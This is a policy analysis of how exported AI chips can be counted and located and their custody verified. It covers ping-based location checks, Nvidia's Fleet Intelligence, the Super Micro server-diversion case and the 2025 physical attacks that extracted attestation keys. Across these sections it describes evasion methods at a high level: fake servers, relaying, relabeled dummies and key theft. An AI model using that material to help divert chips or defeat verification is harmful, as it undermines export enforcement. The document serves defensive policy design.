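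The usual defense is to require several independent servers to each rule out the forbidden country. With three servers, an operator has to corrupt all three instead of just one. Each server then has to be close enough to the chip to rule the country out by itself, which is easy when distinguishing Abu Dhabi from China but very hard when distinguishing Singapore from Johor.

The later IAPS design would save money by renting servers from cloud companies. That makes sense for tracking chips in general, but under operator custody the cloud company is often the party being checked. Microsoft shouldn't host the servers that locate its own chips, and a landlord like Khazna shouldn't host the servers that locate its tenants' chips.

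Security also depends on whether the chip or the server does the timing. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus describes a chip that calculates its own location by pinging well-known servers. Inside a private data center, the owner can set up fake servers that answer at once, so the chip wrongly calculates that it is near the real ones. The chip therefore has to authenticate the servers. Fake servers are less of a threat when the landmark server does the timing and signs the result, because the verifier can discard any result without a genuine signature.

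CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the network, to avoid conflicts of interest. Chip designers are obvious candidates because they already certify the keys, but they profit from selling chips. CSET would also use physical inspections to follow up leads from the ping-based system.

### Checking that neighbors are still together

Neighboring systems could also ping one another to detect when one is taken away. Mark Tehranipoor, a professor at the University of Florida and co-founder of Caspia Technologies, described this technique to Semiconductor Engineering. It shows only that the systems are still together, not where they are, so a thief would have to move all of them to avoid detection.

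This could compensate for ping-based location verification being weak at telling buildings apart. If landmark servers established that some chips in a hall were in the UAE, and the other chips proved they were close to those chips, the whole group would be in the UAE. An inspector who confirmed which building a few chips were in could extend that finding to the rest in the same way.

The operator can relay messages between data centers, so a chip's reply over the network proves little about its location unless the reply is timed. Two chips could rule out such relaying by timing each other's replies. Each microsecond of round-trip time allows up to 150 meters between them, so the replies would have to arrive within a few microseconds to show that the chips are in the same building. Signing a reply through the host computer takes far longer, so the chips would need something like Brands and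 Chaum's rapid bit exchange, preferably over the direct links that already connect them.

The comparisons should also include chips in different servers. If a server were stolen, its eight chips would still be right beside each other, so comparisons among them would not show that the server had moved.

### What exists at the end of 2026

The rudimentary H100 prototype that Avellar and Grunewald mention is good evidence that the location of a chip already on the market can be checked without new hardware. It does not show how well the method holds up against an operator who is trying to defeat it.

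In December 2025, Nvidia announced opt-in fleet-management software that customers would install themselves to monitor the health of their GPUs, and said that its chips contained no hardware tracking technology. Reuters reported that the software could also estimate a chip's location by timing messages to Nvidia's servers. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia had demonstrated this capability only in private and had not formally confirmed it. PC Guide, also relaying Reuters, compared the estimate's accuracy to that of an IP address lookup, which can usually identify the country.

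Nvidia released the service to all its data-center customers in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. A small open-source program, the agent, runs on each host computer and sends data to a cloud service that Nvidia operates. Nvidia's attestation service then checks the chips daily or on request. At release, attestation worked only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so Fleet Intelligence could monitor an H100 but not attest it.

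The public documentation describes a much weaker location feature than the one Reuters reported. Nvidia's *Grouping and Tagging* explains that customers sort their machines into "compute zones", each representing a region or a data center, and can edit a zone's GPS coordinates. Nvidia's *Inventory* adds that the agent passes the zone to the service. According to Nvidia's *Usage*, the zone is an optional label that whoever enrolls the machine can set, overwrite or leave blank. An operator that moved its servers to another country could keep the old label.

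The release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*, which cover versions 1.1 to 1.9, also don't list any feature that calculates a location from reply times. Nvidia could be doing this on its own servers without announcing it, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* says the service uses communication delays. But a customer or regulator relying on the published features would have to trust the operator about where the chips are.

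Version 1.5 added inventory reports digitally signed by Nvidia. The signature would stop an operator from altering a report after Nvidia issued it, but the address in the report would still be typed in by the operator rather than measured.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional, would become mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. Nvidia described the service as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and said it already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia did not give a start date, list the chips, or say what would happen to a company that refused.

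Microsoft's data centers in the UAE appear to fall outside the requirement because Microsoft is American. G42 and Humain might be covered, depending on how Nvidia defines a neocloud. Before accepting a Fleet Intelligence report from any of these companies as proof of location, BIS would need to know whether the location came from a timed, signed reply or from the operator's label. For a timed reply, BIS would also need the reply time, the position of the landmark server and the speed Nvidia used to convert time into distance.

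## Which kinds of operator dishonesty would chip evidence expose?

Signed and timed replies help against an operator that loses or sells chips, but do nothing against one that keeps every chip in place and rents it to the wrong customer. It also matters who is dishonest. If senior managers know about the diversion, the company's inventory, entry logs and reports to BIS may all contain the same lie. Sometimes the head office is honest and the culprit is a local unit or partner, such as a country manager or the landlord's technicians. An honest operator can also be the victim of a supplier that delivers fewer chips than it billed for, or older chips with new labels.

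An honest head office can use chip evidence to check on local staff and suppliers. Microsoft's staff in the United States could challenge every GPU in Abu Dhabi without relying on anyone there to inspect the hall. They could also catch a supplier's relabeled chips on the first day, because attestation reports the hardware model. If the company itself is dishonest, only an outside verifier will use the evidence honestly, and the evidence's value depends on how much of the checking system the company controls.

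### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang of the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The office set out the allegations in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

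Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. The servers went to that company through Taiwan, and a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. In a few weeks of spring 2025 alone, at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China.

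Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits as the orders grew. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment accuses Liaw and Chang of working to lift the holds. It also accuses Chang of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data-center space for its purchases. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* reports prosecutors' claim that a company auditor who should have been at one inspection was entertaining himself elsewhere.

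The defendants allegedly filled rented warehouses with thousands of non-working dummy servers. They allegedly used some of these dummies for Super Micro's audit in August 2025 and again for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Before that inspection, Sun and a broker allegedly loosened labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them onto the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. Avellar and Grunewald, who also draw on the indictment, add that one defendant posed during the inspection as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

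Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and goes on trial in March 2027, so the allegations against him and Chang remain unproven.

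Super Micro is not a defendant, and its chief executive has called the company a victim. In August 2026 it announced that an investigation led by its board had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. An earlier internal investigation, in 2024, reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion, according to *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026), although by the prosecutors' timeline the smuggling was already going on.

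The case concerns a manufacturer's sales to a customer that claimed to be keeping servers in warehouses, not a hyperscaler (a very large cloud company, such as Microsoft or Amazon) running its own data center. It is therefore poor evidence of how often hyperscalers cheat. It is better evidence of how a check can fail, because the company's auditors and the government's inspectors were both at risk of trusting the same stickers.

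### Why a signature is better evidence than a label

Anyone who has seen a serial number can print it on a label, so a matching label proves only that whoever prepared the box knew the number. A chip's correct answer to a new challenge is stronger evidence because nobody can prepare it in advance.

If the inspector in the warehouse had picked a few boxes, plugged in the servers and sent each GPU a challenge, a non-working replica would not have answered. A working server with other GPUs inside would have returned valid signatures from the wrong keys. The same test would catch a trick that worries Avellar and Grunewald, in which someone removes the identifier from one chip and attaches it to another.

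A more sophisticated dummy could contain a small computer that forwards the challenge to the real chip in China. The inspector can make this much harder by unplugging the server's outside cables and sending the challenge from a laptop connected directly to the server. Timing the reply would guard against a hidden radio link, because a signal takes at least 13 ms to travel from Singapore to the nearest part of China and back.

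The drawback is that a boxed server has to be powered on before it can be tested. An eight-GPU server can draw about 10 kilowatts, more than an ordinary wall socket supplies, so an inspector in a warehouse could test only a small sample. A signature also would not have exposed the man who allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant. To detect impostors, Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of everyone present against a list that the company submits beforehand.

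### Missing chips

The simplest fraud is to report chips that were never installed. An operator might declare 100,000 chips after installing 95,000 and sending the other 5,000 from the port to a buyer in China. Its custody records could still look perfect, with an invoice, a delivery note and an inventory entry for every chip. The chip evidence would show that 5,000 chips with keys on the registry had never produced an attestation.

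The operator can claim that those chips are still in their crates, waiting for power or cooling. That may be true, and neither the inventory nor the lack of a response is enough to tell. A license could limit this excuse by giving each chip a deadline, perhaps 90 days after export, to answer its first challenge. If a chip misses the deadline, someone should open the crates. Even a rough inspection of the building can help. Avellar and Grunewald note that if a site could not hold the reported number of chips, a violation is likely, even if the inspector has no list of serial numbers. The allegedly false leases in the Super Micro case would have helped prevent this sort of question about the site.

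Chips removed later leave more of a trail. An honest operator will have a work order, a door log entry and probably some camera footage, though a dishonest technician can record a theft as a hardware failure. The chip stops responding to the verifier's challenges for good or, if the new owner relays them, responds too late. Because the verifier knows when the chip last passed a challenge, it can ask for door logs and footage from just the hours that followed instead of a whole year.

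When a chip stops responding, investigators know which period to examine, and the custody records may show who was in the room then. Neither the loss of contact nor the records can prove that a chip written off as dead really failed. CSET expects location checks to help mainly by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive.

### Chips moved within the country

Suppose 1,000 chips move from an American company's hall in Abu Dhabi to a local firm's hall in Dubai. The move could violate the export authorization, because US rules also cover transfers within a country. It could also matter a great deal in practice, because the chips' new guards would not answer to an American company.

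Chip evidence is weak at exposing an undisclosed move from Abu Dhabi to Dubai, because the signatures remain valid and the chip count remains correct. The cities are about 130 km apart, so a landmark server in Abu Dhabi would need to receive a reply within about 0.87 ms to rule out Dubai, and signing alone could take longer than that. The verifier might notice a sudden change in reply times or network addresses, but an operator can disguise both.

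Custody evidence is much better than chip evidence at revealing missing chips, provided that it comes from someone honest. A rack-by-rack inventory will show that the chips are gone, and a guard at the loading dock will have seen the trucks that took them. A surprise visit from head office would probably expose the dishonesty if only the local staff are involved, but an outside inspector has to find the empty racks if the whole company is dishonest.

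Neither kind of evidence will reliably show who controls the chips after an undeclared move. CSET would make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be and for reporting when it is elsewhere, even after several changes of owner. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. A seller and a buyer could then not each claim that the other was supposed to report the move.

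### Undeclared chips

An operator may also have more chips than it admits, perhaps because it bought smuggled ones or wants to exceed a limit on the site's computing power. Custody reports and chip challenges are designed to check chips that are already on a list, and neither the official inventory nor a count of registered chips will include the extra ones. Large electricity bills or an employee's tip might reveal them.

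The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons, has had a similar problem. Avellar and Grunewald write that it initially relied heavily on mechanical inspections of individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then moved to a "state-level approach", in which it uses a broad range of information about a country's nuclear capabilities to decide what to check.

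Avellar and Grunewald think data center inspections should belong to a wider system that looks for evasion as well as confirming what companies declare. The same reasoning applies to attestation. Even if every declared chip in Abu Dhabi responds to an attestation request, the verifier still doesn't know whether the operator has undeclared chips in a second hall across town.

Avellar and Grunewald also look to nuclear and missile inspections for ways to watch a site between visits. The IAEA uses cameras in containers that reveal tampering, and United Nations inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. Cameras at a data center's loading dock could record undeclared servers arriving, which challenging a declared chip cannot do. The operator might replace the video with an AI-generated feed, so they suggest cameras that identify themselves cryptographically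 and are placed within view of one another. The cameras would still not cover a building the verifier didn't know about.

### Suppressed reports

An operator can block challenges, unplug servers or claim a network fault, and it can write its outage logs to support that claim. The verifier cannot tell whether the chips stopped responding because of the operator, a broken switch or the host state's seizure of the building.

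An operator can withhold bad results more easily if it runs the test itself. In the scheme that Avellar and Grunewald outline, BIS would ask exporters or chip users to start the checks. An operator could then run a check, see that 500 chips were missing, and send nothing until it had an explanation ready. A safer design would have the verifier choose the time, send the challenges and receive the replies directly.

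The verifier also needs to notice missing reports. For customer checks, Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS automatically check exporters' reports against licenses and shipping records and flag any missing reports. BIS could do the same for chips by comparing each round of replies with the full list of exports. A license could then treat a long, unexplained gap in a chip's replies as a violation, which would put the burden of proof on the operator. This would not reveal where the chips were, but it would remove much of the benefit of stopping their replies.

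### Computing sold to a forbidden customer

All the frauds so far involve hiding chips, moving them or stopping them from responding to checks. An operator can also commit a serious violation by renting chips to a company that US rules exclude, even if every chip is installed, declared and responding on time. A correct count and location don't show who is renting the chips. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China.

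The November 2026 BIS rule that Morrison Foerster describes depends partly on who a data center's customers are, which attestation cannot show. Nearly all the evidence about them comes from records in the operator's custody: contracts, identity checks, payment records and logs of who used which machines. An operator can falsify these records or misread them by mistake.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest stricter checks on high-risk customers, covering their beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own the company), their directors and their intended use of the chips. An auditor could compare the stated use with the customer's line of business. A small biology laboratory that rents an unusually large amount of computing power, for instance, deserves closer scrutiny. They concede that a sophisticated buyer could set up or acquire a front company whose business explained the demand. A customer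 could also split its work among several cloud companies so that none of them saw all of it. They therefore suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

The chip count can help a little through what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, in which a data center accounts for how its chips were used and tries to show that too few hours are left over for a violation. A hall with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year. Suppose the operator's bills, internal jobs, repairs and idle time add up to 870 million. The missing 6 million hours would be enough to run about 2,700 chips for three months, and an auditor should ask how they were used.

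An independent chip count would stop the operator from hiding hours of use by claiming to have fewer chips. The operator would have to hide them another way, perhaps by recording them as idle time. Electricity records could test that claim, because busy chips use much more power than idle ones. The calculation would still miss chips that were never declared. And even if every hour went to a paying customer, the auditor would not know whether that customer was reselling the computing power to a company in China. The best protection is an operator that wants to know its customers, plus auditors who can question them.

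### When one cause defeats both checks

For frauds that both kinds of evidence can detect, using both should catch more than using either alone. How much more depends on whether they fail for different reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that audits miss 30% of diversions and chip checks miss 10%. If a diversion that gets past the auditors is no more likely than any other to get past the chip checks, the two together miss 3% (0.30 × 0.10).

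Now suppose that in 10% of cases a single cause defeats both, and that the original rates apply to the other 90%. The share that escapes is:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 0.127, or 12.7%

That is more than four times as many, and the common cause accounts for 10 of the 12.7 percentage points. Improving the chip checks so that they miss only 5% in ordinary cases would lower the total to about 11.4%, while halving the common cause would lower it to about 7.9%. Nobody has measured the real rates, but if a common cause is anywhere near this frequent, money is better spent on reducing it than on making timing more accurate.

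Attestation and inspection can both fail for the same reason, and the worst such reason is probably operator control of the chip registry. If the operator sells 500 chips and deletes them from the registry, claiming it returned them to the manufacturer, both checks will pass because the verifier will not challenge those chips and an inspector will not draw them in a sample. The operator should be able to request a registry change, but someone else should approve it, ideally after Nvidia confirms that it has any chips reported as returned.

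An operator that controlled the landmark servers could fake the timing used to check location. An inspector could still find the empty racks, but only by visiting the site. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using location checks first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. This saves money, but it makes the inspections depend on the location checks, because an operator that fakes the timing also avoids triggering an inspection. The verifier should therefore inspect some sites at random, including those with clean records.

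Staff with physical access can cause both the operator's records and the chip evidence to fail. A technician who can falsify a repair record can also reach the chip, and Tee and Happel warn that someone with such access may be able to extract its key.

Auditors have their own reasons to go easy on an operator. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2015) analyzed nearly 17,000 supplier audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, and when the individual auditor had been to the factory before. Aarne and Grunewald's proposal in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* carries a similar risk, because importers would hire the private auditors, whom BIS would accredit and oversee. BIS could reduce this risk by assigning and rotating the auditors itself. It should also not let an operator hire the same firm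 for both the audits and the chip checks.

Nvidia would be a common point of failure even with an honest operator, because an auditor who challenges chips during a visit relies on the same Nvidia certificates as the remote checks. Nvidia also makes its money by selling chips, so a report that a large customer had lost several thousand of them would be awkward for its business. The Center for AI Safety, which backs a bill to require location verification, quotes Nvidia as comparing the security threat from commercial chip sales to that from jetliners and pickup trucks. But Nvidia has a lot to lose if smuggling leads Congress to restrict its exports further.

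The law gives the company mixed incentives. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are liable for what happens to chips after resale only if they had "knowledge" of a planned diversion. A location service could give them that knowledge, so a company might prefer a service that reported less, even though BIS guidance forbids exporters from deliberately avoiding relevant information.

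Individual employees can also act against their company's interests. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, with illegally exporting AI servers to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Those charges don't concern forged certificates. But an insider who could certify a key held outside any chip could make a missing chip appear to respond, and perhaps only an inspector who opened the server would notice.

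## Why does chip evidence still need a trusted party guarding the machines?

Signed and timed replies are reliable only if the device key stays secret, because someone with a copy of the key could answer for a chip that is no longer there. Compromised firmware would be just as damaging, since whoever controlled it might be able to make the chip sign false reports.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the key is fused onto the GPU and that, once approved firmware has loaded, the hardware blocks any change to it until the next reset. These defenses work well against someone who can only send the chip commands. Someone with physical possession of the machine has many more ways to attack it, and the makers of secure processors don't promise to stop all of them.

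### What the vendors exclude

In products sold as "confidential computing", a processor encrypts a program's memory and isolates the program so that even the machine's administrator cannot read the data. The processor also issues an attestation to show a remote customer that the protection is on. Intel has two versions, SGX for single programs and TDX for virtual machines (the software-defined computers that cloud customers rent). AMD's version for virtual machines is SEV-SNP. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs can join such a protected environment, but only if the host computer has a suitable Intel or AMD processor.

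In a technical paper, Intel (2026) rates how well its memory protections work. Every rating is "Yes" against attacks by software. The ratings are lower for physical attacks, which require hands-on access to a chip or its host computer. For these, Intel gives "Partial" for keeping data secret. It gives "No" for preventing changes to the data in the basic mode and "Partial" in a stronger one. It gives "No" in both modes for preventing replay, in which an attacker puts back an old copy of the data.

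Memory encryption provides only partial secrecy because the same data at the same memory address always looks the same once encrypted. It protects less well against someone who can watch the memory change than against someone who sees it once. Intel's older design for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and servers needed up to a terabyte.

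AMD was blunter after researchers reported a physical attack on its processors in 2025. Its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company "does not plan to provide mitigations since physical vector attacks are out of scope". Both vendors designed these products for data centers and left physical security to whoever runs the building.

### The 2025 attacks on server processors

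For years, excluding physical attacks seemed to matter little because they looked expensive. Earlier research had put the cost of equipment for one kind of attack at about $170,000. In 2025, three studies showed that an attacker could carry out that kind for $1,000 or less, using a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
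| Research teams | KU Leuven, Birmingham | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Georgia Tech, Purdue and others |
| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 (newer) |
| Protections broken | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Equipment cost | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| What was lost | Secrecy and integrity of protected memory | The key behind SGX attestation | The key behind SGX and TDX attestation, and secrets inside AMD virtual machines |

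Researchers at KU Leuven built the cheapest device, Battering RAM, and needed only limited access to a server's motherboard to use it. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack affects all systems with DDR4 memory, particularly those running confidential workloads in public clouds.

WireTap and TEE.fail did more damage to attestation because they extracted signing keys. WireTap took under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) took their key from a machine with Intel's highest trust status, "UpToDate". They could then use it to sign any report, including reports for software that had no protection.

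Intel did not treat this as a flaw to fix. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel lists the affected processors, from the fourth generation of its Xeon server line to Xeon 6, and says the research doesn't change its "previous out of scope statement". Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has also indicated it cannot repair the memory encryption in existing processors through an update, so the weakness will remain for as long as those servers are in use.

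The first victims were blockchain networks, which had let anyone with a valid attestation join from anywhere. The WireTap team used a forged attestation to enter one network's test system and obtain its secret key material. According to the Ritual engineer's post, every network that published a response to the attacks either already vetted its operators or started to. The networks that had relied on attestation without custody abandoned that approach after attacks with a $1,000 device.

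### Which stolen keys would defeat a count or a location check?

These attacks extracted the key belonging to the server's main processor. A chip count depends on a different key, the device key inside each GPU, and none of the three teams reported extracting one.

TEE.fail affected GPU attestation indirectly. Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's confidential-computing check with an attestation from a GPU in a different computer, while running their own work without any protection. They could do this because the host processor and the GPU produce separate evidence. In Intel's combined check, for example, Intel itself verifies only the processor's part. Once the researchers could forge that part, they could pair it with genuine GPU evidence from another computer.

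A customer who wanted to keep an AI model secret would have lost that protection without knowing it. A verifier counting chips would have lost much less, because the borrowed attestation still came from a real GPU and the verifier counts each device key only once.

Ping-based location verification would also still work if the operator had a stolen host key, provided that the GPU signs the challenge and the landmark server does the timing. Forging a report from the host processor doesn't shorten the round trip to a distant GPU. The check would fail if it relied on a protected program on the operator's host computer to measure the time, because the operator could use the stolen key to forge that program's report.

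| What the attacker has | Chip count | Ping-based location | Claims about software on the host computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A host processor's attestation key | Still sound | Still sound if the GPU signs and the landmark server does the timing | Open to forgery |
| One GPU's device key | Can include that chip after it has gone | Worthless for that chip | Mostly unaffected |
| Control of GPU firmware through a flaw | Doubtful for every chip with the flaw | Doubtful for every chip with the flaw | Doubtful if they rely on the GPU |

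Scher and Thiergart call protecting the GPU's key from theft the main security issue when chips report their own location for export verification.

Getting the key out of a GPU is probably harder than attacking the host processor. The 2025 attacks watched or altered traffic between a processor and separate memory modules on the motherboard, whereas the memory of a GPU like the H100 is inside the same package as the processor. That rules out the same cheap device, but another method might work. Any estimate of what an attack would cost is also uncertain, because the price of attacking host processors fell by a factor of 170 with little change in the hardware.

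A smuggler would have to attack each chip separately, because each GPU has its own key, but a firmware flaw could affect every chip of the same model. An administrator might be able to exploit the flaw remotely, so guards are little help against it. Nvidia would need to fix the flaw, and the verifier would need to reject chips that still report the old firmware version, although a chip that an attacker already controls might report a false version.

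### What guards and locked doors add

Physical attacks take time with the machine, which custody makes hard to get. The Ritual engineer's post describes a Google data center as having armed guards, biometric access control, round-the-clock cameras, and six layers of physical access control. It describes Amazon's and Microsoft's sites as comparable. An outsider would have to get equipment past all this, attach it to a live server and retrieve the results, probably with several people aware of it.

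Suppose someone found a way to copy a GPU's device key in 15 minutes, as quickly as the TEE.fail attack. One person working in an unguarded warehouse could then copy 500 keys in 125 hours, or about three weeks of work. In a staffed hall with cameras, that person would also have to justify spending all that time handling servers that aren't broken.

An insider has a better chance of copying the keys, especially a technician who handles broken servers. An operator can reduce this risk by vetting technicians, sending them in pairs and matching each visit to a repair order. Camera footage should go to someone outside the site, because a local manager who wanted the keys copied could also delete the recordings.

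Repair and disposal need special care because they take chips out of the data hall. When a GPU comes back from an outside workshop, it signs with the same key as before, and the signature doesn't show whether someone copied the key while the GPU was away. The operator presumably can't replace the key, since it is fused into the chip. Repairs should therefore happen on site where possible, and chips that have been outside should get more frequent physical checks.

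A chip that fails permanently should go back to Nvidia or be destroyed in front of a witness, and the verifier should stop accepting its key on the day the chip leaves the data center. Otherwise, someone could use a copy of the key to keep producing attestations for a chip that the operator never reported as failed, or a chip reported as failed could be used elsewhere.

Guarding the servers only after delivery isn't enough. If someone copied the keys while the servers sat in a freight warehouse, the chips would still pass every challenge in Abu Dhabi. The trusted company, or a shipper it trusts, has to control the servers from the factory onwards.

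It also matters who the guards work for. In a leased hall like Khazna's, Microsoft's custody protects the keys only where Microsoft has its own locks, cameras and escorts.

Guards work for the operator, so they offer little protection from the operator itself. The usual argument for trusting a large cloud company is that it would lose far more from a scandal than it could gain by attacking its own machines. This is persuasive for Microsoft or Google, which have enormous businesses to lose and many employees who might expose an attack, but less so for a young neocloud whose most valuable asset is the chips in its data center.

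### Proving that a machine is in a guarded hall

If attestation is reliable only in a guarded building, a customer or verifier needs to know that the machine is in one, which ordinary attestation doesn't show. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind WireTap and TEE.fail, said in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), "We don't know where the hardware is." His team recommends location checks and lists of individual processors known to be in secure places, among other defenses.

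"Proof of Cloud" is the general name for evidence that a machine belongs to a known data-center operator. The most thorough version is Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, designed and tested. It combines Intel's attestation with evidence from a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip on the server's motherboard. In the stronger of its two forms, DCEA works roughly like this:

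1. The cloud company certifies the key of the TPM in each of its servers, which identifies the machine as its own.
2. When the server starts, the TPM records fingerprints of the host's software. A second signing key, tied to the TPM, works only if that software is an approved version.
3. The protected virtual machine puts a fingerprint of the second key into its own attestation, which Intel's system signs.
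4. The verifier sends a new random number, receives both reports, and checks that they refer to the same key and agree about the software that started.

The virtual machine's attestation names the key that the TPM report must carry. An operator therefore can't run the virtual machine in a basement and borrow a report from a genuine cloud server, because that report would carry a different key. Rezabek and colleagues prove mathematically that this method is secure even if an attacker controls all the software on the host.

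The researchers' tests on Google Cloud suggest that the DCEA check takes little time. A report from a virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds, Intel's attestation about 0.05 seconds and the comparison about 0.2 seconds, for a total of roughly 0.6 seconds. On the researchers' own server, Intel's attestation took about 1.1 seconds. Either time is fine for a daily check but useless for measuring distance, because light could circle the Earth more than four times in 0.6 seconds. DCEA identifies a building's operator through certificates, so it complements a timed challenge but cannot replace one.

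The proof holds only if nobody tampers with the hardware, the server was sound when it arrived, and the cloud company issues certificates only for machines in its own data centers. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data center as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party". That is reasonable for a bank that rents computing power through an intermediary. But in BIS's case, the cloud company is the exporter's customer or the exporter itself, and BIS wants to check, among other things, whether that company is honest.

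DCEA would still help an honest head office. If Microsoft in the United States controlled the certificates, local staff in Abu Dhabi could not pass off a machine in another company's hall as one of Microsoft's, but they could remove a machine that already had a certificate.

*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) points out this problem in Platform Ownership Endorsement, a simpler scheme from Intel. The data-center company signs a statement that a particular processor is in its inventory, and the verifier compares the processor's identity with the statement. A colluding operator could remove the machine, and it would keep passing the check until the statement expired or the company updated its inventory. Short expiry dates would limit the damage, and a ping-based check would help if the machine went abroad, but a move from Abu Dhabi to Dubai would probably escape both.

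Parts of this already exist. Google has a public registry where anyone can look up a processor's identifier to check whether the processor belongs to Google, and Flashbots, a blockchain infrastructure company, has built the lookup into its verification software. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* shows customers how to check both the host and their virtual machine. The registry lookup would also expose many TEE.fail-style forgeries, because a key stolen from a private server carries that server's identifier. Microsoft has a comparable feature, a certificate chain showing that a virtual machine runs in Azure.

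Intel's endorsement scheme is at an earlier stage. According to the Ritual engineer's post, Intel had published the specification but not the tools to use it. DCEA is still a research prototype and needs features that few clouds offer. Of the five providers Rezabek and colleagues compared, only Google supported both forms.

A third approach is to send people to inspect the hardware. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a database of hardware that its members have tied to real cloud facilities. Human witnesses confirm each processor. The alliance also plans cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring, but neither was running when the Ritual engineer assessed the project. In December 2025, alliance member zkVerify (2025) described a round of the human checks and said a sixth machine would follow in the coming weeks. By comparison, the example hall with 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 servers.

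All of these schemes identify the host computer but not the GPUs inside it. A technician could move eight GPUs out of an endorsed server and the server would still pass. To cover exported chips, the host's report would also have to list its GPUs' device keys, and the GPUs would have to confirm they were connected to that host. Even with these checks, the cloud company would still be vouching for its own building.

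### Could a tamper-proof enclosure replace the guards?

Another option is to put a protective enclosure around the chip itself. A tamper-evident enclosure shows marks or records an alarm if someone opens it. A tamper-responding enclosure acts at once, for example by erasing the key or disabling the chip.

A tamper-evident seal helps only if an inspector sees that it is broken. An operator with several months between inspections could copy the keys and sell the chips before anyone looked. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority could certify machines outside the big cloud companies by combining attestation with tamper-evident enclosures and intrusion records. That authority would take over part of the cloud company's role in guarding the machines.

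The second kind could protect a key even when nobody is nearby. It is part of the proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), in which a secure processor sits beside the AI chip, checks how the chip is used and can enforce rules on it. An enclosure around both would disable the device if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version could take less than two years to design and test, and that companies could then fit it to existing chips.

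Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, are more cautious about the enclosure than about the rest of the design, because physical defenses are much harder to verify than software and chip logic, which experts can check with formal methods. Commercial tamper protection is usually designed for lower stakes, and Aarne and Petrie think governments may need to develop something new together. Countries that distrust each other could nest several enclosures, each from a different country.

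An enclosure also has to be sound when it leaves the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose thorough tests on perhaps one finished device in 1,000, including a test that the device disables itself. If a saboteur had compromised 1,000 devices, these tests would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. With 100 compromised devices, the chance falls to about 10%. Those odds may be acceptable if the aim is to stop a smuggler from selling thousands of chips, but they are poor protection for an AI model's weights, since Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a model might require only one compromised device.

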